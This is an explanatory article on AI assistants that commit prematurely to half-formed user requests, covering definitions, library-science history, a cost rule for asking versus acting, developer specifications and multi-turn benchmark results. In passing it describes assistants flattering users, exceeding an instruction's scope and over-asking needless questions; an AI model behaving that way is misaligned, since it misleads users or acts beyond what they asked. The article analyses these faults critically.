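# AI assistants that act on half-formed requests: whether training causes it, how to measure it and how to reduce it

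## What it means to act on an unfinished request

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language and increasingly does the work itself, such as drafting a letter, changing code or booking a room. Premature commitment is the fault of acting on one reading of a request, or delivering a finished product, before the user has decided or stated what they want.

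Suppose a user writes, "I've been wondering whether the newsletter should go monthly", and the assistant returns a year's publishing schedule and a finished announcement to subscribers. Both documents may be good, but the user was thinking aloud and now has two pages to read that are based on a decision they have not made. If the assistant had instead replied with six questions about send dates, archive policy and subject lines, it would have made the opposite mistake, over-asking, which means asking questions that the user cannot answer or whose answers would not change the result.

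### Complete, underspecified and unformed

The announcement would be the right response to a slightly different message, such as "We're going monthly from March. Draft a short note telling subscribers." This request is short but complete. It leaves some details open, such as the greeting and the order of the sentences, but any reasonable choice would satisfy the user. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) calls such details "underconstrained".

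Now suppose the user writes only "Draft the note telling subscribers we're going monthly". The user knows that the change starts in March and that people who paid for a year of weekly issues will get some money back, but mentions neither. An underspecified request like this one leaves out something the user already knows and could supply if asked. The assistant can get the missing information in a single exchange by asking a clarifying question, which is a question meant to learn something that would change what the assistant does.

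The original musing is a case of unformed intent. The user has not decided whether to change the frequency, so there is no start month or refund policy to recover. The user still has preferences. If shown some alternatives, they would accept a few, reject others, and work out what they wanted by doing so.

Researchers differ on what counts as an unfinished request. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. This definition covers both details the user left out, such as the refund, and decisions the user has not made, such as the month. It is too broad for judging an assistant, because a question that recovers an omitted detail does not help when the user has yet to decide.

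The assistant has only the words to go on, and they may not show which situation it is in. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes missing information from ambiguity. An ambiguous request contains its competing readings. For example, "make the newsletter shorter" could mean fewer articles or briefer ones, and a careful reader will notice both. When information is missing, nothing in the wording shows it. The instruction to draft the note reads well without the refunds, and a model can guess at what is missing and produce a confident page.

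Users who haven't yet worked out what they want may be unable to answer even a sensible clarifying question. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the formal draft, and can say only "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what type of unique tone, but the user isn't sure. They find a very emotional draft too much and a cooler one too distant. After several more attempts, they realise they want something restrained that still reveals a good deal about them.

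Kim and colleagues describe this with sets, where I_t is the set of requirements the user has formed by turn t of the conversation. Then I_0 ⊆ I_1 ⊆ … ⊆ I_T, and at any turn the user can ask only for what is already in I_t. If a request is merely underspecified, the user has formed all of I_T at the start but mentions only part of it. If intent is unformed, I_0 is smaller than I_T, and the user forms the rest when the assistant shows or asks about something that the user then recognises. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It assumes that users already have leanings to discover, and that a requirement once formed never goes away. The sets therefore can't represent a case where the newsletter user likes the idea of a monthly schedule for ten minutes and then drops it, as might happen.

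The essay case also shows that producing something early is not always a mistake, since the drafts helped in a way the question could not. A rough draft offered for reaction is different from a finished announcement, and an assistant needs a separate rule for choosing whether to draft, ask or wait.

A person can also be clear about an idea without being committed to it. Ram and colleagues borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between a desire, which a person weighs against other desires, and an intention, which settles what the person will do. The newsletter user could have a detailed picture of the monthly edition, down to the page count, and still be only considering it. An assistant that understood this picture correctly would still be wrong to act on it. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 interactive systems for tasks such as writing, coding and design, and almost none of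 them distinguished desires from intentions. They acted on whatever the user communicated.

### What librarians already knew

Reference librarians were dealing with this long before anyone could type a half-formed thought into a language model. Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) describes how a felt need turns into a stated question, in four levels:

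- The visceral need may be only a vague dissatisfaction, which the person probably cannot put into words.
- The conscious need is an ill-defined area of indecision. If the person talks about it, the statement will probably be ambiguous and rambling.
- The formalized need is a rational statement of the question in concrete terms.
- The compromised need is the question recast to suit what the person expects the library's files to deliver, so that somebody with a problem asks for a particular book.

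Taylor bases the levels on earlier work by himself and James Perry, and offers them as convenient points on a continuum. To learn about practice, he taped interviews with librarians and information specialists. People tended to arrive at the desk with a compromised question, and a skilled librarian could work back from it. One request for a directory address became a search on molds. Someone who asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned out to need material for a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. "My function is to help him decide what it is he wants," one librarian said. Asking about purpose was a good way to start, since people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it.

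This led Taylor to separate commands from inquiries. A command asks for a specific item that the person has already assumed will meet the need, and the librarian hands it over without further discussion. An inquiry, in his view, describes an area of doubt and stays open to negotiation.

In Taylor's terms, the newsletter message expresses a conscious need, worded the way people talk to a colleague, but the assistant treated it as a command. His cases also suggest that a request can sound decided when the user isn't. Someone who writes "Send me a template for a monthly newsletter" may be just as undecided, but have already compromised the request to fit what they think the software does, and an assistant that checks only for hesitant phrasing will miss this.

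Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, used a similar observation to criticise the design of search systems, and they describe their idea as a restatement and perhaps an extension of Taylor's. The systems of the time returned the document that most closely matched a query. That works if people can specify what they need, but Belkin and colleagues thought that they usually cannot. On their account, a search begins with an "anomalous state of knowledge", in which the person recognises that what they know is inadequate for some problem but cannot say precisely what would put it right, because they lack the knowledge they are looking for. The system therefore matches an attempt to describe missing knowledge against documents written by people who know their subject.

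They allowed that people can sometimes say exactly what they require. For everyone else they proposed to stop demanding a specification. The user would describe the problem in two or three paragraphs and the system would infer the gap from that. It would then show an abstract, explain why it had picked it, and revise its picture of the problem from the user's reaction, allowing for the possibility that the need had changed in the meantime. (The study did not get far with testing the dialogue.)

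An anomalous state of knowledge differs slightly from unformed intent. The person at the search terminal lacks information about a subject, while the newsletter editor may know everything relevant about newsletters but not have decided what they want. In both cases, the person has no finished specification in their head, so a helper cannot extract one, however skilfully they ask.

### Faults that are easy to mistake for it

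Premature commitment often shares a response with other faults, and it is easy to blame the wrong one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, lists "hallucinations", the false statements that language models sometimes invent, among the known limits of current systems. If the announcement cites a reader survey that never took place, the assistant has invented a fact. But an announcement can be premature even if every sentence in it is true. The two errors are harder to tell apart when an assistant fills in something that only the user could settle, such as "starting in March". It seems better to count that as premature commitment, because the user hadn't yet chosen a date that the assistant could have checked.

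Agreeing too readily, which researchers call sycophancy, concerns the assistant's opinion of an idea. An assistant that only called the monthly plan brilliant might be flattering the user, but it would not have committed them to anything. If it instead wrote "I think this is a mistake, but here is the schedule", it would be acting prematurely while disagreeing.

An assistant can exceed the scope of an instruction only if the instruction is clear. If a user asks it to change "weekly" to "monthly" in the website's footer and it also rewrites the About page, it has exceeded a request that was plainly limited to the footer. The musing about the newsletter has no scope to exceed because it isn't an instruction.

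A rough check for premature commitment is to imagine that the user had already decided and wanted the work done. The schedule and announcement would then be welcome, so the only problem was that they came too early. The survey would still be invented, the praise would still be flattery, and the new About page would still be unrequested, so those are separate problems.

### How developers train an assistant

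Some researchers blame training for the habit, and following that argument takes some idea of what training involves.

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, teaching it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer anyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". One base model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some notes about the calendar. A fully trained assistant stops after giving the name and the dates in office.

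The next stage is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The model is still trained to predict text, but the examples now are questions with good answers, and from them it learns the form of an assistant's reply.

In preference training, people or other models compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model that can score any answer. The assistant then generates many answers, and training adjusts it towards the kind that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the compared pairs. Unlike imitation, which works token by token, preference training judges whole responses and also teaches the model what to avoid. It shapes much of an assistant's manner, including its warmth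 and formatting. However, the reward model only approximates what people want, and if developers optimize for its scores too hard, the assistant becomes less helpful even as its scores rise.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with an automatic check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code. A program compares the result with a known answer or runs unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should, and the model earns the reward if it passes. Developers use the method where they can write such a check, and it is hard to imagine one for a half-formed request like "I've been wondering whether the newsletter should go monthly".

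### Turns and simulated users

Researchers usually count one user message and the assistant's reply as a turn. A single-turn test has one such exchange, and a multi-turn conversation has several.

An AI agent, a model with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, may act many times before it replies. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) allows at least 100 tool calls per turn in its software tasks. An agent that mistakes a musing for a request at the start of a turn can do a lot of unwanted work by the end of it.

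A user's request can also change from one turn to the next. Tack and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a restaurant in New York. The person might later add that they are vegan, which was true all along. They might instead change New York to Brooklyn, or find a restaurant and ask to book a table, which is a new task. An assistant that searched New York before the user mentioned Brooklyn did not act prematurely, because the user had asked for New York and meant it at the time.

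Testing or training an assistant on whole conversations requires a user, but studies with real people are hard to scale up and hard to repeat exactly. Researchers therefore often use a user simulator, a program that plays the user and is usually a language model itself. In Laban, Hayashi and colleagues' *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), the simulator holds a complete instruction cut into pieces. It opens with the general aim. After each reply, it reviews the conversation, picks the piece that fits most naturally, rewords it and sends it. It sends at most one piece per turn and stops when the assistant answers correctly or the pieces run out. Laban and colleagues call this set-up simplistic and idealized. The simulated user rarely goes off topic, and by the end it has always supplied enough information to solve the task.

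A simulator like this can stand in for a user who is slow to say what they want, but not for the newsletter editor, because it has the finished instruction before the conversation starts. Kim and colleagues designed their simulator to address this gap. Their simulated user cannot state a requirement until the assistant's replies have helped to bring it out, and until then can only give hints like "maybe another type of pet?" Even so, a language model writes the full list of requirements beforehand, working backwards from an existing story, article or drawing. The simulated user doesn't know what it will end up asking for, but its requirements are already fixed, and the newsletter editor's may not be.

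## When an assistant should act, ask or wait

Suppose the newsletter user has made up their mind and writes "Draft the note telling subscribers we're going monthly", without mentioning the refunds. The assistant can guess what's missing and write the note, or ask first. The better choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how bad a wrong guess would be.

### A rule for requests with something missing

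Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess matches what the user wants. A right result is worth V to the user, a wrong one costs them L, and each question costs them c in time and attention. If the assistant acts at once, the user can expect

pV − (1 − p)L.

If it asks one question, and the user knows the answer and gives it, the result will be right and the user gets V − c. The advantage of asking is the difference between the two:

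(V − c) − [pV − (1 − p)L] = (1 − p)(V + L) − c.

So asking is worthwhile when (1 − p)(V + L) is greater than c. V + L is the difference in value between a right result and a wrong one, and 1 − p is the chance of getting the wrong one.

If p = 0.7, V = 10, L = 5 and c = 1, acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 and asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. With the other values unchanged, asking is better only while c is below 4.5. If the assistant needs several questions to get the note right, c is subtracted once for each, so at c = 1 asking four questions is still better than acting, but asking five is worse.

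Most questions make the assistant's guess more likely to be right without making it certain. A question that raises the chance of being right from p to q is worth (q − p)(V + L). In the example, going from 0.7 to 0.8 is worth 1.5, which is enough to justify asking. Asking whether the note should sound friendly might raise the chance only to 0.72, which is worth 0.3 and is not enough. A question whose answer would change nothing is worth zero but still imposes the burden c on the user, so asking it is always over-asking.

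The number most likely to be wrong is p, because the assistant has to estimate it and nothing in the wording shows that the refunds are missing. Suppose the model is 95% sure of its guess. The expected loss from guessing then looks like 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, less than the cost of a question, so the model goes ahead. If the true probability was 0.7, the user gets an expected 5.5 when they could have had 9. An overconfident model can apply the rule perfectly and still commit too early. (The same sum applies to a model in training, with the reward in place of the user's benefit.)

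### Stakes and second chances

If the assistant can send the note to the whole mailing list itself, a wrong guess might annoy hundreds of subscribers and require an apology. If L is 100, asking is now better even when the assistant is 98% sure, since 0.02 × 110 = 2.2.

With a draft on the screen, however, the user can reply "you forgot the refunds" and have a correct version a minute later. They still get V, less only the effort of correcting the guess. The gap between a right guess and a wrong one shrinks from 15 to, say, 2. The expected loss from guessing is then 0.6, so the assistant should just write the note.

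This depends on the user noticing the omission. If they miss it one time in five and send the note out themselves, the average gap is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 110 = 23.6, and asking is again the better choice. A line above the draft such as "I've assumed nobody is owed a refund" makes a bad guess much easier to catch, though it doesn't improve the guess itself.

| Situation | Chance of a wrong guess | Gap between right and wrong | Expected loss from guessing | Better choice if a question costs 1 |
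|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note goes out as written, at modest stakes | 0.3 | 15 | 4.5 | Ask |
| The user will catch and correct any mistake | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | Act |
| The user misses one mistake in five and sends the note | 0.3 | 23.6 | 7.1 | Ask |
| The assistant emails every subscriber, but is nearly sure | 0.02 | 110 | 2.2 | Ask |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes the same trade-off in words, and its examples fit the arithmetic fairly well. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant another one. A wrong guess wastes only a few seconds. If a user asks for the Giants' roster, the assistant should ask which team they mean, because the name could refer to any of three teams in two sports. It needn't ask if it remembers that this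 user follows San Francisco, because that memory raises p without any effort from the user.

If a developer asks for code to be translated from Python to JavaScript with no other output, the assistant should return the code without asking where it will run. The output may go straight to another program, with nobody there to answer a question.

The assistant can also change the action so that a mistake does less harm. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to archive the emails instead and to show the user the list before unsubscribing. It is no surer which emails matter, but the user can recover archived emails and correct the list.

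Unnecessary questions can also make later ones less useful. OpenAI warns that users who are asked to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. The questions would then still interrupt them without helping them catch mistakes.

### When there is no answer to recover

The rule assumed that the user can always answer. Suppose they can answer only with probability a, and the assistant otherwise acts on its guess. Asking then gains a(1 − p)(V + L) − c. With the original numbers and a = 0.2, the gain is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the question is no longer worth asking, though it clearly was before.

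If a user says "I've been wondering whether the newsletter should go monthly", p no longer has a meaning, because p is the probability of matching what the user wants and they haven't settled on either schedule. The assistant might reasonably think there is a 60% chance that they will end up going monthly, but acting on that forecast would be making the decision for them.

Questions also work differently here. The user can't yet answer "Which month would you like to start?", but "What's making you think about it?" might help. In answering it, they may realise that they are tired of the weekly deadline and that a shorter weekly issue would solve the problem. The question would then have helped them decide, which is much how Taylor's librarian saw the job. The user may equally shrug, as the essay writer did when asked about tone. The assistant can't work out the value of such a question beforehand,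 because it depends on what the user does with it.

These cases need a different standard. A reasonable one is whether the response helps the user's own thinking, and how little trouble it causes them if it doesn't. By that standard, the finished schedule and announcement are a poor response, while three lines comparing weekly and monthly would be a decent one even if they turned out to be useless.

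### Alternatives to acting and asking

Stating an assumption suits underspecified requests best. OpenAI suggests that, instead of asking a trivial question, an assistant should often state an assumption the user can correct. In one of its examples, a user wants a whole business trip to London booked. The assistant replies with a single list of assumptions (non-stop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 limit) and asks once whether to go ahead. Stating an assumption helps less when the user is only musing, as in the newsletter example. If the assistant writes "I've assumed you've decided to go monthly" above two finished documents, it is honest about its guess, but the user still has two documents they did not ask for.

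A conditional answer leaves the decision open and explains what it depends on. For example, an assistant could tell a user who is considering making a weekly newsletter monthly, "If the weekly deadline is wearing you out, monthly would help. If readers have stopped opening it, monthly could make that worse." OpenAI has a similar example, in which a user on ChatGPT's free plan says they have been curious about upgrading, mostly want coding hints and polished emails, and are short of money. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers a summary of both plans to compare and says the free one may be enough.

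The assistant could also sketch something, such as a five-line list of what a monthly issue would contain. Two sketches are probably safer than one, because a monthly plan shown alone can look like a settled decision. Adding a sketch of a shorter weekly issue presents the monthly plan as one possibility among others. The sketches should be rough enough that the user doesn't feel bad about throwing them away.

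An assistant can sometimes help by reflecting the thought back, as in "It sounds as though the deadline bothers you more than the readers do". OpenAI recommends something similar when a user writes that they aren't sure they like their boyfriend anymore and asks whether to break up with him. It says the assistant should leave the decision to the user and invite them to think back to when things started to change. OpenAI gives a reply that begins "Honestly? Yes" as an example of what not to do. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, from the research organisation Forethought, goes further. It proposes that an AI system should prompt people to consider whether they need more information, more options or other people involved. For the newsletter, that might just mean suggesting that the user ask some subscribers, since much more would be a heavy response to a passing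 thought.

The assistant can also keep its reply very short, since someone who is thinking aloud may only need room to continue. If they did want a full answer, they have to ask again, which takes about as much effort as answering a clarifying question.

### The case for drafting early

There is a good argument that all this caution is misplaced, and that the assistant should produce something straight away.

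Venkatesh Rao's *Intentions have a surprising amount of detail* describes moving his old blog to a permanent archive with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Rao made hundreds of decisions over 16 sessions and found that he had opinions at every level of the project. He could not set a goal and leave Claude to finish, because "the goal isn't fully defined, until the project itself is done". Each stage created new choices, and he learned his preferences by facing them. He couldn't separate the choices he cared about from those he could delegate in advance, because the two were mixed together at every level.

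If Rao is right, opening questions will miss a lot even with a patient, articulate user who knows what project they want, because many of the relevant choices don't exist until there is something to look at. A draft also lets the user consider many choices at once. A one-page note to subscribers, for example, contains a start date, a reason for the change, a tone and a refund policy, and the user only has to react to the parts that bother them. Reacting to a draft is easier than specifying one, as Kim and colleagues' essay writer found.

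The argument can also apply to someone who hasn't decided anything. Reading "From March, we'll be writing to you once a month" in a draft might be the quickest way for the newsletter user to discover that they would hate to send it, and the assistant can write the draft in seconds. Holding back also has a downside, even when it is justified. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, says this is usually the case and that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'".

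This seems right as a defence of drafts that the user treats as experiments, but it is a weaker defence of finished products. Rao himself calls "one-shotting" (getting the whole result from a single instruction) a myth, because it takes many rounds to bring out a person's preferences. His way of working requires the user's attention throughout, which he enjoys giving. He had also decided to move the blog before he began, so he was much further along in deciding what he wanted than somebody who is wondering about a monthly schedule. His evidence is also limited to his own account of his projects, and he is an experienced builder.

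An assistant can draft a page quickly, but the user still has to read it, and a polished page takes the same time to read no matter how long it took to write.

### The case against polish

The more serious worry is that users who receive a finished product will stop considering questions they hadn't settled. Someone given a complete monthly schedule for a newsletter may start moving dates around and never return to whether it should be monthly. Polished writing also hides the assistant's guesses, since a fluent sentence based on an assumption looks like any other.

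That mechanism is plausible, but it is a conjecture about how people react to drafts. Experiments have tested a related worry, that people stop making an effort once an assistant has done the work for them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States.

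In the first trial, participants did 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" to get the answer. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right, so Liu and colleagues took skipping as a sign of giving up. The second trial repeated this with some fixes to the design, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test.

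The table gives the results for the three unaided problems at the end of each trial. Cohen's d is the difference between the groups measured in standard deviations, and values around 0.2 are usually considered small.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: AI group / control | Cohen's d | Skipped: AI group / control | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | −0.42 | 20% / 11% | 0.25 |
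| Fractions, repaired design | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.19 | 10% / 7% | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The first row probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could solve enough by copying answers. The exclusions, which also covered a failed attention check, removed 41 of 163 people in the control group and only 6 of 191 in the AI group. The trial may therefore have compared a filtered control group with an almost unfiltered AI group, as the researchers acknowledge. In the second trial, they screened people with a short test before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, then took it away. The gap in problems solved fell by more than half, and the gap in skipping was no longer distinguishable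 from chance. The reading trial also screened people beforehand and found both effects again, in a much smaller sample. The evidence that people do worse once the assistant is removed is therefore firmer than the evidence that they give up more.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly used it to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This doesn't establish that an assistant which hints does less harm than one which answers, because people chose for themselves how to use it. Liu and colleagues caution that the pattern is not necessarily causal. The few who ignored the assistant solved 89%, well above the control group, which suggests that different kinds of people made different choices.

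The trials didn't test half-formed requests. Every problem was complete and had a right answer, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted. The trials compared having an assistant with not having one, so they can't show whether an assistant that waited or asked would have done better. They also measured a skill a few minutes later, and the newsletter user may not want to get better at writing announcements. Askell and colleagues accept any reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as relying on an assistant for code without wanting to learn to write it. The trials do make it more plausible that people put less effort into what they do next after getting a ready-made answer. That would be a real loss if the user would otherwise have gone on to decide whether to go monthly, but it would take another experiment to find out whether this happens.

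### What developers say they want

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, while a user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, avoid making too many assumptions about what the user "really" wants, and ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity". If it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Anthropic provides no formula for these decisions because it generally prefers cultivating Claude's judgment to giving it rules.

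OpenAI's 2025 text has more detailed instructions and favours acting more strongly. The assistant should typically "take a stab" at the request and say what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous or difficult. It should start preliminary work while it asks, where possible. In one exception, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband. The assistant should ask about tone and shared memories before writing anything, because a generic card would not help the user much. These instructions have the lowest level of authority in the document, so context alone can override them.

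OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record two principles for agents that were added in September 2025: stay within an agreed scope, and limit and disclose side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the outside world. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which guessing is fine as long as the mistakes do little harm.

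The 2025 text is no longer current. OpenAI's release notes list smaller updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and a larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the new version around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version adds a subsection on using conversations and memories to understand what people intend, and defaults on supporting their ability to choose for themselves. Both additions should help users who haven't decided what they want. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. The older wording on questions and assumptions is therefore probably still a fair guide. Mowshowitz also complains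 that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

The newsletter musing is one of the hard cases. Under Anthropic's approach, the most plausible interpretation of "I've been wondering whether" is that the user is wondering, and writing a finished announcement would read far too much into it. The advice to ask when a request is ambiguous doesn't help much, because the sentence is clear. OpenAI's advice to take a stab at the request applies only if there is one. A model that treats the musing as a request will write the announcement, offer to adjust it, and appear to have followed instructions.

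Other passages in OpenAI's 2025 text, however, discourage acting on unclear requests. They tell the assistant never to pursue goals on its own that the user hasn't stated or clearly implied, and they call it "counterproductive" to carry on regardless when a user is unsure how to express what they need. A model trained on this text would have reasons to hold back if it recognised the situation.

Both companies acknowledge that their models may not behave as described. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

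## Measuring it when a request arrives in pieces

Researchers usually test how an assistant handles incomplete requests by splitting a complete instruction with a known answer into pieces, giving the assistant one piece at a time, and measuring how much worse it does than when it gets everything at once. Laban and colleagues established this method in 2025, and several later studies have reused their tasks or design.

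### Cutting up one instruction

One of the instructions is a school maths problem about Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can build 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will he take to reach 60? Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

Cut into five pieces, or shards, the problem looks like this:

1. How long does Jay need to get ready?
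2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two of them melt every quarter of an hour.

The pieces after the first can arrive in any order. An assistant that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will say three hours, which is correct for the pieces it has so far but wrong for the full problem.

A language model first splits each instruction into pieces and rewrites each piece as something a person might type. The researchers then give models all the pieces at once, both in order and shuffled, and drop any instruction on which the score falls below 80% of the original. They check and edit the remaining instructions by hand.

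The simulated user then gives the pieces to the assistant, which isn't told that more is coming. Another model sorts each reply into one of seven types: an answer attempt, a single question, a string of questions, a discussion, a set of conditional answers, a refusal or an empty message. Only answer attempts are scored.

Laban and colleagues explain, in the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, that the assistant can make one attempt per piece of the request and gets credit for its best. This scoring is generous because a wrong early answer lowers the score only if it makes the later ones worse.

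They compare three ways of delivering the same request:

- **Full:** the original wording, in one message.
- **Concatenated:** all the pieces as a bulleted list, in one message.
- **Sharded:** one piece per turn.

The concatenated request is a control. It uses the same pieces as the sharded request, so if a model does well on the concatenated request and badly on the sharded one, the rewording can't be the cause.

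### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Models give different replies to the same words, so Laban and colleagues run every instruction ten times in each condition. If S₁, …, S_N are the scores out of 100 from N runs of one instruction, they calculate:

- average performance: P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

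Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. The researchers calculate both for each instruction, then average across all instructions.

Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of its runs on ten instructions. It might solve six of them every time and the other four never. Its aptitude is then 60 and its unreliability 0, because each instruction has the same result on every run. Or it might solve nine of them six or seven times in ten, and the last one never. The average is still 60, but aptitude and unreliability are now both 90, because the model can solve nine of the instructions but sometimes fails each of them.

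These measures are coarse on pass-or-fail tasks. An instruction that a model solves in all ten of ten runs has an unreliability of 0, while one it solves in eight has an unreliability of 100. A large rise in unreliability can therefore mean only that a model that always succeeded now sometimes fails.

### The 2025 result

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations covering six kinds of task: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. On average, models scored 39% lower when the request came in pieces. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. When the pieces were joined into one message, models kept 95.1% of their score on the full request, so the rewording explains little of the fall.

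The 39% is a relative drop, and its size varied a lot between tasks. GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions, but from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Models that reason at length before replying did no better than the others.

This result is now historical, because the strongest models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from spring 2025 and newer ones have long since overtaken them. The ICLR 2026 version repeats the headline numbers, except that one diagram gives the fall in aptitude as 15%. That version also describes the experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of natural conversation.

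Splitting a request into just two pieces can make a model much less reliable. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with the whole request, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. Laban and colleagues point out that these instructions were more complex than usual, so splitting a simple request in two might reduce reliability less.

On one extra task, translating a German document, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well when the text arrived two sentences at a time as when they had all of it. New sentences rarely make the translation of earlier ones wrong, whereas the melting in Jay's problem changes the whole answer. This fits the idea that early work does harm mainly when later details can overturn it.

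### Do early answers cause the failures?

Laban and colleagues suspected that models were answering too soon and then building later answers on their mistakes. To check, they sorted the Python and maths conversations by how far into the conversation the assistant first attempted an answer.

| First answer attempt | Average score |
|---|---|
| In the first 20% of the conversation | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
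| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| In the last 20% | 64.4 |

Conversations with the latest first attempts scored more than twice as high as those with the earliest. This pattern doesn't quite hold for every model, although Laban and colleagues say it does. Between the last two rows, OLMo-2 dropped from 47.3 to 26.4, DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 66.4 to 50.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell slightly.

The table can't prove that waiting helps, because the assistants chose when to answer. A model may wait more often on problems where something is obviously missing, and those may also be the easier problems. Comparing runs of the same instruction would control for difficulty. Making the same model wait on some runs and not on others would be better still.

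Success may also make the first attempt look later for a purely arithmetical reason, even if the assistant didn't wait. Suppose an assistant always makes its first attempt on turn one of a five-piece problem. If it gets the answer right on turn two, the conversation ends there, so the first attempt came halfway through. If it never gets the answer right, the conversation lasts five turns, and the same attempt came a fifth of the way through. This would happen if the researchers counted the turns that took place, which is the natural reading of their description, but not if they counted the turns available.

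The length of the answers is more direct evidence that parts of early attempts remain in later ones. Correct Python programs averaged 850 characters when models received the request in pieces, compared with 668 when they received it in full. The models seem to have patched an old program when they should have started again.

However, some failures have little to do with answering early. In the summary task, where the user adds documents at every turn, the models neglected documents from the middle of the conversation. At turn eight, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, compared with only 8% each for turns two and three.

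### When the user changes course

In July 2026, Tack and colleagues extended the method to users who correct themselves or move on to another task. A changing request is hard to score because existing benchmarks have an answer only for the original version. The team therefore built each conversation backwards from a final turn with a known answer.

One of their search questions asks for the name of an ancient village. It gives three clues: the village belongs to a landmark dating back to 1350, the landmark has a trail of a certain length, and it lies a certain distance from Santa Fe's airport. In the new version, the user arrives at this complete question only at the end. There are three ways to get there:

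- **Reveal:** the user holds back some of the clues and adds them later.
- **Revision:** the user first gives a wrong value, such as 1400, and then corrects it to 1350.
- **Switch:** the user starts with a related task, such as finding out how long the trail is, and then asks about the village.

The correct answer at the end is the same as for the original question, and only the final reply counts. The main test uses two changes of each kind, spread over seven turns. On grade-school maths, GPT 5.5 scored 99.0% when given the complete question, 96.0% when the user only revealed details gradually, and 80.5% when the user also made the changes.

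| What the user does | Maths | Database | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for everything at once | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Reveals details gradually | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Revises details | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Switches task | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Does all three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

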